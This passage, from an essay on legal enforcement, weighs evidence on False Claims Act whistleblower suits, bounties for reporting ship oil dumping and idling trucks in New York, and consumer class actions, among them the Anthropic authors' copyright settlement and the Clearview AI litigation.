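The outlier figure also depends on what is assumed about spending without the suits. In the synthetic control, these payments keep rising steadily for another five years. If spending in all four groups had stayed at its level before the suits, the total saving would be $5.56 billion. If it had followed a straight line based on its earlier growth, the saving would be $13.7 billion, and another version of the synthetic control gives $27.6 billion. A change in Medicare's payment formula could also explain part of the fall, since Leder-Luis describes the formula that hospitals exploited as the one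 in use before 2004. The suits may have helped to bring about that change.

The smaller groups show how much the effect of a suit can vary. Medicare paid hospitals $6,000 to $11,000 for a patient who stayed overnight after the spine procedure, called kyphoplasty, but only $500 to $2,000 for one who went home the same day. After relators sued, spending on short hospital stays fell by $539 million relative to the synthetic control. Spending on outpatient spine procedures rose by $258 million, which offset about half of this saving. Leder-Luis found no evidence that the change harmed patients.

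In the Botox case, whistleblowers accused the manufacturer, Allergan, of promoting the drug for headaches, a use regulators had not approved. About two months after Allergan settled, regulators approved Botox for migraine. Spending then ran slightly above the synthetic control, so the suit penalized past conduct but produced no later savings.

### Why the study cannot tell us what the Act as a whole achieves

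Leder-Luis compares spending after particular suits with what it would have been without them. The study can't compare the Act with having no such law, because every hospital and every kind of Medicare spending in the data was subject to the Act throughout. If the mere risk of a suit deterred some hospitals from fraud, it did so in the comparison series too, so the estimated effect of the suits would not include that deterrence. Leder-Luis therefore regards the estimate as a lower bound on total deterrence.

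The savings might also have happened without relators. Government auditors could have noticed the soaring outlier payments themselves, perhaps a year or two later, and Leder-Luis suggests that automated checks of Medicare's data could now do some of the relators' work. The estimate overstates the Act's savings to the extent that they would have happened anyway. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the deterrence that the study leaves out.

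The four groups of suits are also atypical. They account for about 7% of the money from healthcare settlements, and Leder-Luis chose them partly because they were large and had succeeded. Only 36% of completed healthcare suits recovered any money.

Even so, the suits look cheap for the government. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on healthcare qui tam suits in 2018. The saving outside the outlier group would cover more than 13 years of spending at that rate, so the suits would pay for themselves even without the outlier group. Companies' costs are less certain. Leder-Luis gives only a rough figure for legal fees and none for the extra paperwork they take on to avoid being sued.

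### Whether larger rewards attract baseless suits

Critics of rewards argue that they encourage disgruntled employees to make baseless accusations, which waste the time of the government and of innocent companies. Dey and colleagues tested this with 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012. Each federal appeals court sets rules for the lower courts in its own region, or circuit, and rulings in three circuits raised the amount that relators there could hope to win:

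- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a suit it had not joined.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 a ruling in the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

Dey and colleagues compared outcomes in these circuits with those elsewhere over the same period. Filings rose by 6.9%, though the evidence for this is weak (significant only at the 10% level). The department's investigations became 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 percentage points and the share that settled by 3.0 points, each from an average of about 18%. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would presumably have dismissed more suits quickly, and fewer would have settled.

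These results are weaker evidence of better suits than they appear. Dey and colleagues calculated averages for each district court in each year, and at least a quarter of these court-years had no suits. Judging by their tables, they counted those years as having zero days of investigation and a settlement rate of zero. If so, a single suit of ordinary quality in a year that would otherwise have had none would raise both averages.

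The Ninth Circuit's ruling could also have changed outcomes directly, because it made it easier for relators and companies to settle on their own terms and gave the department a reason to join more suits to prevent deals at the government's expense. Dey and colleagues found smaller effects in fraud cases that the government brought itself, which makes a general increase in enforcement an unlikely explanation. The study gives fairly good grounds for doubting that larger rewards led to many baseless suits, but it doesn't establish that the suits got better.

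Dey and colleagues also found no sign that larger rewards discourage internal reporting. In the cases for which they had court documents, 54% of employees who sued had complained inside the company first, and this share did not fall when the rewards grew.

### How the cost of suing screens out weak evidence

Law professors Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that the main advantage of a qui tam suit is that bringing one takes time and money. An informant usually knows better than the government how strong their evidence is. If reporting is free, a person with a vague suspicion has as much reason to report as a person with copies of the false invoices, and an agency with few staff may struggle to tell them apart. A relator and their lawyer stand to lose what they put into the case if it fails. People with weak evidence expect to lose, so they don't sue.

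A simple example shows how this works. Suppose an informant gains W by winning and loses L by losing. Suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is greater than

L / (W + L)

With a gain of $200,000 and a loss of $50,000, this threshold is 20%. Someone with a 60% chance of winning sues, and someone with a 5% chance doesn't. If reporting costs nothing, L is zero and both report. Both also report if the gain rises to $2 million while the loss stays at $50,000, because the threshold drops to about 2.4%.

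Casey and Niblett conclude that raising rewards can lead to more fraud, because a government that spends its time on weak claims catches fewer offenders and deters others less. Their *Dodd-Frank's Missed Opportunity on Whistleblower Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) makes the same criticism of the securities regulator's programme, which pays for tips that cost the informant almost nothing. They don't object to large rewards, provided that informants who turn out to be wrong also have more to lose.

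Dey and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with this model, since larger rewards did not lower the share of suits that settled. One possible explanation is that people with strong evidence also stay silent, because they can lose their jobs for suing even if they win. A larger reward may persuade some of them to sue, along with some people whose evidence is weak, so the average quality of suits depends on which group responds more.

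The cost of suing may deter some suits, but many unsuccessful ones are still filed. Casey and Niblett cite figures up to September 2009, when the government had recovered money in 1,076 of the 1,134 suits it had joined (95%) but only 239 of the 3,920 it had not (6%), or 26% overall. The gap suggests that the department's lawyers do much of the work of distinguishing strong suits from weak ones among those that the cost of suing does not deter. It doesn't show that the government's help wins cases, since the department tends to join the strongest ones.

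These figures also give a rough idea of the *precision of reports*, the share of reports that turn out to be true. They are imprecise because relators drop some true claims that would cost too much to pursue, and some innocent companies settle to avoid the risk of a trial. In Leder-Luis's data, successful healthcare suits levelled off at around 75 a year after 1995, while the number that failed kept growing. If that pattern has continued, the record number of filings in 2025 may add more weak cases than strong ones.

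### What relators risk and what they gain

In the court documents Dey and colleagues studied, 68% of relators were current or former employees of the company they sued. Customers, the closest equivalent to a chatbot's users, made up 4.5%. Their suits settled about half as often as employees' (14.5% versus 27.3%), perhaps because customers see less of what goes on inside a company.

Many employees said they faced retaliation for speaking up. Of the 897 who first complained inside their company, 546 said it ignored the problem and 505 said it fired them, while 275 reported no retaliation. These are the employees' own accounts, from lawsuits in which they had reason to stress how badly the company had behaved.

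Their later careers were less bleak. Dey and colleagues found profiles of 89 relators on a professional networking site. On average, these relators started their next job about a year after leaving the company. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% of them and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The remaining profiles had too little information to tell. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep such a profile, so outcomes for relators overall could be worse.

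Dey and colleagues also compared 86 of these relators with coworkers who had held similar jobs. The researchers had no income records, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. By this measure, relators ended up 7% to 9% worse off, or as much as $6,500 a year. Relators were no more likely than their coworkers to get divorced or go bankrupt.

Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of it. Their estimate is probably too low because they seem to have allowed for failure twice. They multiplied the chance of a settlement by an average settlement that already included cases with no settlement. In Leder-Luis's records, relators received a total of $5.49 billion from 5,967 completed suits, or about $920,000 per suit before lawyers' fees.

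But most relators receive far less than the average, because a few very large payments raise it. About two thirds of the suits recovered nothing, and in half of the successful ones the relator's share was under $229,000. Most people who sue can expect to wait several years and receive nothing, which may discourage cautious people even if their evidence is good.

### Whether a private person may sue for the government

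The Act's future depends partly on the courts, because some judges doubt that the Constitution lets private people enforce the law on the government's behalf. The leading case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. The government declined to join her suit, and a federal judge in Florida dismissed it in September 2024. The judge held that a relator acts as an officer of the United States, and that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers.

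On September 1, 2026, the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Eleventh Circuit Narrowly Upholds Whistleblower Provisions of False Claims Act* (2026), the court reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role ends with the case. A relator also receives at most one payment and has no successor. Every other appeals court that has ruled on the question has also upheld qui tam suits.

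The ruling leaves two other constitutional arguments for the lower court to decide. One relies on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the other on the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are carried out. Both concern whether the president has enough control over relators. The Eleventh Circuit also did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority, although the Florida judge had found that they do.

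The challenges are likely to continue. Cleary Gottlieb notes that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in hearing the question, and that two Fifth Circuit judges want to reconsider their own court's approval of qui tam suits. Suits the government has declined to join are most at risk, because the relator acts with the least supervision in them. Barring only these suits would eliminate relatively few successful cases, judging by the 6% success rate up to 2009. If relators could not sue at all, the government could still act on informants' tips, but Congress would have to find another way to pay the informants.

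### Harms that cost the government nothing

The Act applies only where someone cheats the federal government out of money. Casey and Niblett illustrate this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose team the US Postal Service had sponsored under contracts that ruled out doping. Another cyclist, Floyd Landis, could sue on the government's behalf because the Postal Service is a federal body. Private sponsors deceived in the same way could not use the Act.

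The hospital's billing system could give rise to a qui tam suit, because it costs taxpayers money through false claims on the government. The homeowner who pours paint thinner down the storm drain takes no public money, so nobody along the stream could bring such a suit. For the same reason, neither could the sister who never gets an apology, nor people who pay too much for bottled water because vending machines have fixed the price.

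The Act also does little to help when an agency already knows about misconduct and tolerates it. In 2008 an official investigation found that staff at the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties on oil and gas from federal land, had accepted lavish gifts from the industry, and that officials had awarded contracts improperly. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute in several cases. Casey and Niblett point out that relators could do nothing about this, because the misconduct was hard to describe as a false claim and the investigators' report had already made it public.

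Some suits protect people other than taxpayers. The Justice Department says its healthcare cases often protect patients from unnecessary or dangerous treatment, and it also pursues contractors who knowingly break the government's cybersecurity rules. But damages are based on what the government lost, however badly anyone else was hurt. A needless procedure that leaves a patient in lasting pain may cost Medicare only $2,000, and a suit over that one bill would seldom be worth a lawyer's time.

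## Bounties for reporting ships and idling trucks

A government can impose fines for harm that costs it no money, and it can give a share of the fine to people who report the harm without having suffered it. Two American programmes use such bounties against pollution. One rewards sailors who report ships for dumping oily waste at sea, and the other rewards New Yorkers who film idling trucks and buses. The victims can almost never complain themselves, because oil spreads far from anyone who saw the ship, and people who breathe exhaust in the street seldom know which truck it came from.

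Usually only the crew know that a ship is dumping, so these cases depend on evidence from a few insiders. Anyone on the pavement can hear an idling truck, and New Yorkers now send in more than 100,000 complaints a year. Sailors can choose when to report and New Yorkers can choose where, and their choices don't always suit the people the pollution harms.

### From a hidden valve to a $375,000 award

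Oil from a ship's engines mixes with water in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. International rules require the crew to pass this water through a separator before discharging it and to record every transfer in an Oil Record Book. Some crews pump the waste overboard through a "magic pipe", a detachable bypass that they hide before inspectors arrive. According to the Center for Public Integrity, US authorities cannot prosecute dumping in international waters, but they can prosecute false records, bypass devices and lies to investigators. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court may give up to half of the fine to whoever supplied the information that led to the conviction.

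Emmanuel Nestal, a crew member on the *Diamond Queen*, told the US Coast Guard that the ship was discharging untreated bilge water. His photographs and videos showed that someone had altered the engine room's emergency pumping system so that it could empty the bilge tank. He pointed out a valve in a place that inspectors don't normally check, and handed over a log of tank levels that the chief engineer had falsified to match the Oil Record Book. Other crew members confirmed his account.

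The shipping company, Misuga Kaiun, made a plea agreement and received a $1.5 million fine. Prosecutors asked the court to give Nestal the maximum award of $750,000. The judge granted half of that in *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2020). Nestal had taken part in at least one of the illegal discharges, and about three others had helped the investigators, though only after the Coast Guard approached them. The company had promised not to retaliate, which weakened the argument that Nestal needed the money in case he could no longer work at sea. Even so, his $375,000 was more than any single informant had received in the earlier cases that prosecutors cited.

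The people who know most about a hidden pipe are often the sailors who used it. Banning payments to them would mean losing some of the best evidence, but paying them in full would let them profit from pollution they had helped cause. The judge compromised by paying Nestal a smaller share.

### How many cases begin with the crew

Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) covers 100 prosecutions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships between 1993 and 2017, and credits whistleblowers with detecting the violations in 76% of them. Courts awarded 206 informants more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. The awards came to about 12% of the $270 million in sanctions, but the $270 million includes cases with no informant, so informants' usual share of a fine was higher.

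The count comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in showing that rewards work. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), which criticises the awards, cites a lower Justice Department figure: over half of prosecutions involving oil-water separators began with a whistleblower. By either figure, many of these cases would probably not have been brought without reports from the crew.

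It is harder to tell whether the money persuaded them. In 2010 a crew member of the *Iorana* passed an inspector a note about illegal dumping. It said "we must protect our environment and our marine lives". Four of the crew later received $125,000 each. The writer may have cared about the sea, wanted the reward, or both.

The firm's count is also weak evidence of how accurate reports are, because it covers prosecutions and leaves out tips that came to nothing. Stephen Kohn, a partner in the firm, points out that no reported case shows a whistleblower being punished for inaccurate information under the Act, but people are seldom punished for honest mistakes. It is more reassuring that inspectors can check a report by looking for the pipe and comparing the ship's records with its tanks.

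### Waiting for an American port

Shipping companies complain that the reward encourages sailors to delay reporting until it benefits them. According to Maritime Professional, some crew members have collected photographs, videos and notes for months, often while the dumping continued, and handed them to the Coast Guard on reaching a US port. In one Maryland case, the ship had called at 16 ports in eight months and company managers had visited it four times. The operator objected that the informant had not alerted anyone during that time.

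A sailor who tells the company straight away may stop the dumping but earns nothing under the Act, while one who waits to report it at a US port may earn hundreds of thousands of dollars. Waiting also gives the sailor time to take more photographs, which make a conviction more likely, and a longer record of dumping could justify a larger fine. Michael Chalos, a lawyer for shipping companies, told the Center for Public Integrity that owners spend heavily on preventing pollution but "can't outbid the government".

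John Cruden, a former senior Justice Department official, answered the companies' objections by asking, "how else would you know?" Dumping often happens at night, far from land, and ships may stay in port for only a day or two. Complaining on board can also be futile. On the *Chem Faros*, the chief engineer ordered the crew to dump 13,200 gallons of oily waste, and eleven days later an oiler slipped a note to an inspector.

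Companies reply that sailors can bypass the ship's officers and contact managers on land, but that may not be safe either. In a case against Overseas Shipholding Group, an engineer who had accused the company of wrongdoing was on the way back to the Philippines when a hotel night clerk helped them reach the Coast Guard. Prosecutors blamed the company's managers on land as well as its crews. The company paid $37 million, and a dozen sailors received $437,500 each.

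These cases show why sailors might not trust their employer. They don't justify eight months of silence if a sailor could safely have reported sooner. But the examples of delay come from companies that were contesting awards, and they don't show how often crews wait or how much extra oil goes into the sea as a result.

Courts can reduce the temptation to wait without abolishing the reward. In a Texas case, an informant signed a declaration that he knew of no violations, then gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs a few days later. Prosecutors requested $500,000 for him, but the court awarded $200,000 after the company objected. In Florida, the judge considered how promptly Nestal had cooperated.

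Reducing awards for late reports affects sailors' behaviour only if they know about the reduction beforehand, and in 2012 the courts had no fixed standards. Maritime Professional proposed that judges ask how long the informant had waited, whether the delay was justified and whether the company had ignored an earlier report. This would give sailors who were only collecting more photographs a reason to report sooner, without reducing the award for those who had good reason to wait.

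### Filming trucks in New York

New York City has banned idling for more than three minutes since the early 1970s, and the law has long allowed residents to claim part of the fine. Few did so until the late 2010s, when the city began to promote its Citizens Air Complaint Program. The programme covers trucks and buses but not private cars.

*Citizens Air Complaint Program*, the official guide from New York City's Department of Environmental Protection, requires residents to submit a video of at least three minutes and four seconds that shows the number plate and captures the engine's sound or smoke. An observation of exactly three minutes fails because it must be longer than three minutes. Next to a school or a park, the limit for trucks is one minute. Residents have 90 days to file, and a false statement is a crime.

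Two officials review the complaint. If they accept it, the department issues a summons, and the city's hearings office decides whether the company broke the law. The resident receives money only if the hearings office upholds the summons and the company pays. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio and Billy Idol Announce Campaign to End Idling*, the reward is 25% of the fine, or $87.50 of a $350 fine. The department leaves some cases for residents to pursue themselves, and they receive 50% of the fine if they win.

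The number of complaints has grown quickly. The figures below for 2019 and 2023 come from Streetsblog NYC's *City Reverses Course and Bans More Idling Near Schools and Parks* (2024), those for 2022 from its *City Now Allows Cough Plateless Vehicles to Cough Break Idling Law* (2023), those for 2024 from WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*, and those for 2026 from the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026).

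| Year | Complaints | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9,070 | 25 |
| 2022 | nearly 49,000 | 134 |
| 2023 | about 80,000 | 219 |
| 2024 | about 124,000 | 339 |
| 2026, to May 21 | 62,680 | 445 |

At the pace of early 2026, the city would receive about 160,000 complaints that year. Most idling cases now come from residents, because the police have almost stopped writing idling tickets.

In 2024, about two thirds of complaints led the department to issue a violation. Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that the hearings office finds against the company in 90% of cases. If both rates apply to the same complaints, about 60% of all complaints succeed. The share of complaints that are accurate may well be higher, because a complaint can fail over a missing number plate or a video that is a few seconds too short, even if the truck was idling. WDEF reports that 95% of complaints are "substantiated",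 but does not explain what that means.

### Large rewards and unpaid fines

WDEF reports that the two highest earners made $895,737 and $748,825. The larger sum equals more than 10,000 payments of $87.50, though the number of cases is probably smaller because fines can reach $2,000 and some residents receive half. Rohit Aggarwala, then the city's environment commissioner, said "we do not need to make them millionaires". The amount a resident earns explains why some people treat the work as a full-time job, but it has no direct bearing on whether the complaints are true.

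Companies can delay paying for a long time. The wait between a complaint and its hearing is usually at least 15 months. Meyer reports that Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors state and city government, analysed 13,837 hearings scheduled for one month in the summer of 2026. Companies had already postponed 19% of them, and the rules let them do so without giving a reason. Go New York Tours, which runs sightseeing buses, owed more than $2.1 million in unpaid fines. Another operator had paid two of the 84 fines that the hearings office had upheld against it.

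The city can collect idling fines when it tries. In May 2026 it announced that it had recovered more than $9 million from Amazon, which had owed more than any other company.

Delay also makes it harder for a well-meaning company to correct its drivers. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zach Miller, Director of Metro Region Operations* (2024), a representative of the Trucking Association of New York said that complaints reached companies an average of nine months after the event, and that the hearing came nine months after that. A driver who idles at the same stop every working day could therefore break the law well over a hundred times before the company hears about the first complaint. The New York Clean Air Collective, a group of residents who report idling, also objects to the delay. In Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024), it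 blames the city for understaffing the department.

### Complaints from the richer districts

Aggarwala's most serious criticism was that the complaints came from the wrong places. In September 2024 he showed the city council a map of that year's complaints and a map of the districts the city classes as environmental justice communities, which are mostly poorer and have long had more than their share of pollution. The maps were almost opposites. Most complaints came from central Manhattan, the wealthier parts of Brooklyn and western Queens, according to citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities*.

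The bounty affected where the city looked for pollution as well as where residents did. The department's air inspectors were spending most of their time on these complaints, which took them away from the more polluted districts.

The city pays the same reward wherever a truck idles, which makes this pattern likely. Suppose a resident can film six idling trucks an hour in Midtown Manhattan but only two an hour in the South Bronx, where each truck does four times as much harm. With a 60% chance of earning $87.50 from each video, the resident can expect to earn $315 an hour in Midtown and $105 in the Bronx. The two Bronx trucks do more harm in total than the six in Midtown, but a resident who wants to earn money goes to Midtown. The city would have to pay more than three times as much for each Bronx report to change that choice.

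Even a resident who did not care about the money might film near home or work. The shorter limit beside schools and parks slightly offsets this by making filming quicker where children are likely to be, although the city's wealthy districts have schools and parks too.

The maps show complaints, which depend on how many vehicles idle and how many people film them. They therefore don't prove that residents overlooked large numbers of idling trucks in poorer districts. To separate the two factors, the city would need to count idling vehicles in poorer and richer districts.

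The programme also excludes some of the worst pollution. *Polluting trailers at Hunts Point market would be banned* (Kim, 2026) describes a produce market in the South Bronx that stores food in diesel-powered refrigerated trailers running day and night. According to the governor's office, each trailer pollutes as much in a day as 330 truck trips along a nearby expressway. The idling rules exempt engines that run refrigeration equipment, so a resident who filmed the trailers would earn nothing. In November 2026 a council member from the Bronx proposed a separate ban on such trailers, with fines of up to $5,000.

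Participants have answered some of Aggarwala's criticisms. Hayden Brockett, a volunteer with the Clean Air Collective, denied that money motivates them and told the council that idling had fallen in his own neighbourhood, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Hayden Brockett, Volunteer from New York Clean Air Collective* (2024). The group also says that the programme pays for itself. The city keeps $262.50 of a $350 fine after paying a 25% bounty, so it could in principle hire enough people to process complaints and let its inspectors return to the districts they had left. That would answer the objection about inspectors, but it wouldn't change where residents film.

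In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Kevin McGee, Environmental Health and Safety Professional* (2024), another supporter favours making the programme easier to use for people who do not speak English. This could bring in reporters from districts that now produce few complaints. A bill to translate the complaint website had 38 council sponsors by December 2026 but had not passed.

### The 2026 reform bill

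Aggarwala's remedy was to let companies avoid a penalty by fitting devices that switch off idling engines. Such a device works wherever the truck goes, so a complaint in Manhattan could also improve the air in the Bronx. A 2024 bill, which council member James Gennaro drafted with the department but which never left committee, would have lowered penalties for vehicles with these devices. It would also have halved the bounty and let the city exclude residents who broke a code of conduct, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024).

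Gennaro introduced a successor bill in February 2026. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), it would give companies ways to correct violations, set deadlines for complaints and hearings, change the rewards and add a code of conduct. "The days of the six-figure bounty hunters are over," Gennaro said. The council postponed a hearing on the bill from June to October, and the bill was still in committee at the start of December. A competing bill from the council's speaker, Julie Menin, was also in committee. It would raise the fines and therefore the bounties.

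Smaller rewards would not send reporters to the more polluted districts. If the payment were halved everywhere, an hour's reporting would earn $157.50 instead of $315 in Midtown and $52.50 instead of $105 in the Bronx, so reporting in Midtown would still pay three times as much. Some residents would stop filming, and McGee warned that participation could collapse. The deadlines and the devices look more useful, if the devices work and companies keep them switched on.

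The programme also faces challenges from outside the council. *'Pay-to-Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (Meyer, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would ban the bounties and let buses idle for 15 minutes nationwide. The American Bus Association has sued to end the programme, arguing that it violates constitutional rights to equal protection and due process. *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the Trucking Association of New York and several of its members also sued the city in July 2026.

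### Whether pollution has fallen

Both programmes have led to many penalties, but it is unclear how much pollution they have prevented. The Justice Department's cases against ships brought in more than $200 million in fines over ten years, yet Cruden said in 2012 that dumping was still fairly regular and that prosecutors were probably seeing only part of it. A steady flow of cases could mean the fines don't deter companies, or that sailors have become better at exposing dumping.

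The evidence about idling consists mostly of impressions. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Efraim Rosenbaum on the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024), one participant estimated that idling in his area had dropped to about 20% of its former level. The Trucking Association's representative said the programme created a profitable business but was bad at changing behaviour. Aggarwala thought it did deter idling, but mainly in Manhattan. His view carries some weight because he was criticising the programme at the time. None of these accounts includes counts of idling vehicles or air quality measurements from before and after the programme grew.

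The rise in complaints doesn't show whether idling has fallen, because complaints can rise while idling falls if more people film. Some companies may also have learned to avoid being filmed while idling as much as before elsewhere. In Streetsblog NYC's *Cough Cough DEP Considers Largest Ever Exemption Request to City's Anti-Idling Law* (2025), Brockett says that one charter bus company appears to have hired lookouts, who tell drivers to switch off their engines when someone starts filming.

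A better test would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat. Observers who earned nothing from violations would visit randomly chosen streets in rich and poor districts, without visible cameras, and count idling vehicles. If the city changed the bounty in some districts before others, comparing the counts across districts would show whether the money reduced idling or only moved it out of sight.

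## Class actions for people who each lose a little

Bounties depend on people who notice a harm and report it. A class action needs very few such people, because a few *named plaintiffs* sue for the whole group and a lawyer runs the case for a share of the money recovered. Most victims never complain, and some never find out that they lost anything.

American class actions for money are normally *opt-out*, meaning everyone who fits the court's description of the class belongs to it unless they ask to leave. People who do nothing are therefore still members, whereas someone who gives no rating has no effect on a reward model.

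### From a few plaintiffs to a whole class

A federal court must first *certify* the class, according to *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. There must be too many victims to join the suit one by one, and they must share questions of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class, and the court must expect them to protect everyone's interests. If the suit is for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The people along the stream might meet these conditions, because the same drain polluted the same water. People whose relatives took a chatbot's advice about a quarrel probably would not, because every quarrel has its own facts.

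Most cases settle before certification, so members usually receive one notice about both the class and the settlement. They can claim money, object to the terms, or opt out and keep the right to sue separately. Someone who ignores the notice still gives up the right to sue, and receives nothing if the settlement pays only those who file a claim.

Lawyers typically take around 30% of the money, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Suppose the 200 people along the stream recover their combined loss of 10. The lawyer receives 3, which may be reason enough to bring the case, and each person's share is 0.035. Self-interest then no longer prevents the suit, but Olson's argument applies again when people have to claim their shares. If filling in a claim form takes effort worth 0.04, a self-interested person won't do it.

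### How many people claim their money

The FTC obtained records of 149 consumer settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015, from seven large firms that administer them. The *claims rate* is the share of people entitled to money who ask for it, which the FTC measured as claims divided by the number of people sent a notice. The median was 9% in the 116 settlements that required a claim and had usable figures. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have lower rates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial products, had earlier found a median of 8% in 105 settlements.

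| Main form of notice | Settlements | Median claims rate | Average weighted by people notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed packet | 55 | 16% | 10% |
| Postcard | 22 | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| Email | 26 | 3% | 2–3% |
| All, including mixed methods | 116 | 9% | 4% |

Mailing a packet may not itself cause more people to claim, since companies that can send packets may have better records or closer relationships with their customers. But postcards with a detachable claim form had claim rates close to those of packets, so including a form may help.

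The FTC found no significant link between claims rates and either requirements to submit documents or the size of the typical payment. Half of the settlements had a median payment of at least $69. Claims rates were higher when the notice stated prominently and in plain English that money was available.

Many people may not understand what they have received. In a separate online study, the FTC showed participants emails about a settlement. Only 38% could tell from the inbox that the message was about a class action or a refund, and 49% could tell after seeing the email. About 41% understood how to get the money. Mentioning the class action in the subject line made the email's purpose clearer but made people less willing to open it.

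The FTC's refunds suggest that people want the money even when they don't ask for it. When the agency has a list of customers and mails them cheques, 67% of recipients cash them. When it has to invite claims, usually because its records are poor, only 5% to 20% of potential claimants respond. These are different cases, so the need to file a claim may not account for the whole gap, but low claims rates are poor evidence that victims don't care.

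Members' silence is also poor evidence that they approve of a settlement. In the FTC's sample, about one person in 10,000 opted out and three in a million objected, but most of the others may never have read the notice. The claims rates also leave out victims whom nobody could contact directly, so the share of all victims who claim is probably lower.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

A settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic had a far higher rate. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors sued in 2024. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic must also destroy the downloaded files. The Associated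 Press (2026) reported that the company had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had trained no commercially released model on these two collections.

By April 16, 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the settlement's list, or 91.3%. A book usually has at least two rightsholders, an author and a publisher, and counts as claimed if either one claims it. Suppose each book had one of each, and they decided independently. If 90% of publishers and 10% of authors claimed, 91% of books would be claimed. If authors and publishers were equally likely to claim, about 70% of each would have had to do so to reach 91.3%. Because the figure measures books rather than people, it is consistent with a wide range of claim rates among authors and is not directly comparable to the FTC's 9%.

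An author who splits $3,000 equally with a publisher receives $1,500, more than 20 times the typical payment in the FTC's sample. The FTC found no link between payment size and claims, but the median payment exceeded $500 in only a tenth of its settlements, so its data are weak evidence of what people do for $1,500.

The list of books also helped. Rightsholders could look up a title to see whether it qualified, and for 99.5% of the books, the administrator sent notices to connected people that were not returned. But having people's addresses cannot fully explain the result, because the FTC's low rates were also for people who had been sent a notice.

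The class was unusually well organised. The Authors Guild, other writers' groups and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details. Even so, rightsholders had claimed only 55% of the books eleven days before the deadline. The Guild was urging authors to file, though the approaching deadline would have prompted some of them anyway. For a large publisher, claiming was worth the effort. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the list included 14,087 titles from Bloomsbury, which would bring the company about $21 million at $1,500 each.

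One settlement is not enough to tell how much each of these advantages contributed. The people along the stream have none of them, since each of them loses little, they are not on any list, and they do not belong to an organization of stream users.

Even in this case, the settlement left out many affected authors. The list included only books with a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration, because registration made it easier to prove ownership and seek fixed damages. Authors whose books were not listed can still sue but receive nothing from the settlement. The judge refused to consider their objections because they were not class members. Yet Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) found that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement.

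Opting out was a real choice for people with enough at stake. The administrator received 350 valid requests covering 1,802 books, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits. But the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, did not understand the English notice and first heard of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. The judge let her leave the class late, but someone in her position without such a friend would have remained a member without knowing it.

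Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors see about $3,100 a title as small compensation for a continuing threat from AI companies. Payment has also been slow. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in November 2026, the first payments were scheduled for the week of November 23 and would cover about 70% of each award. Payment will take longer for books whose rightsholders disagree about how to divide the money.

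### The people in Clearview's database

The authors could at least check whether their books were on a list. Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, has affected a much larger and less organised group. It copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to record the geometry of each face. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. These can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion.

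Clearview's customers are now government agencies and their contractors. They gain when the tool finds a match, so their ratings would reward Clearview for collecting more faces. The people in the photographs, most of whom have never dealt with the company, are absent third parties. Other members of the public may benefit, because the tool has helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused.

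After a newspaper exposé in January 2020, people sued in several courts, which combined the cases. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the lawyers negotiated a share of its future value. The appeals court judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, sets out the main terms:

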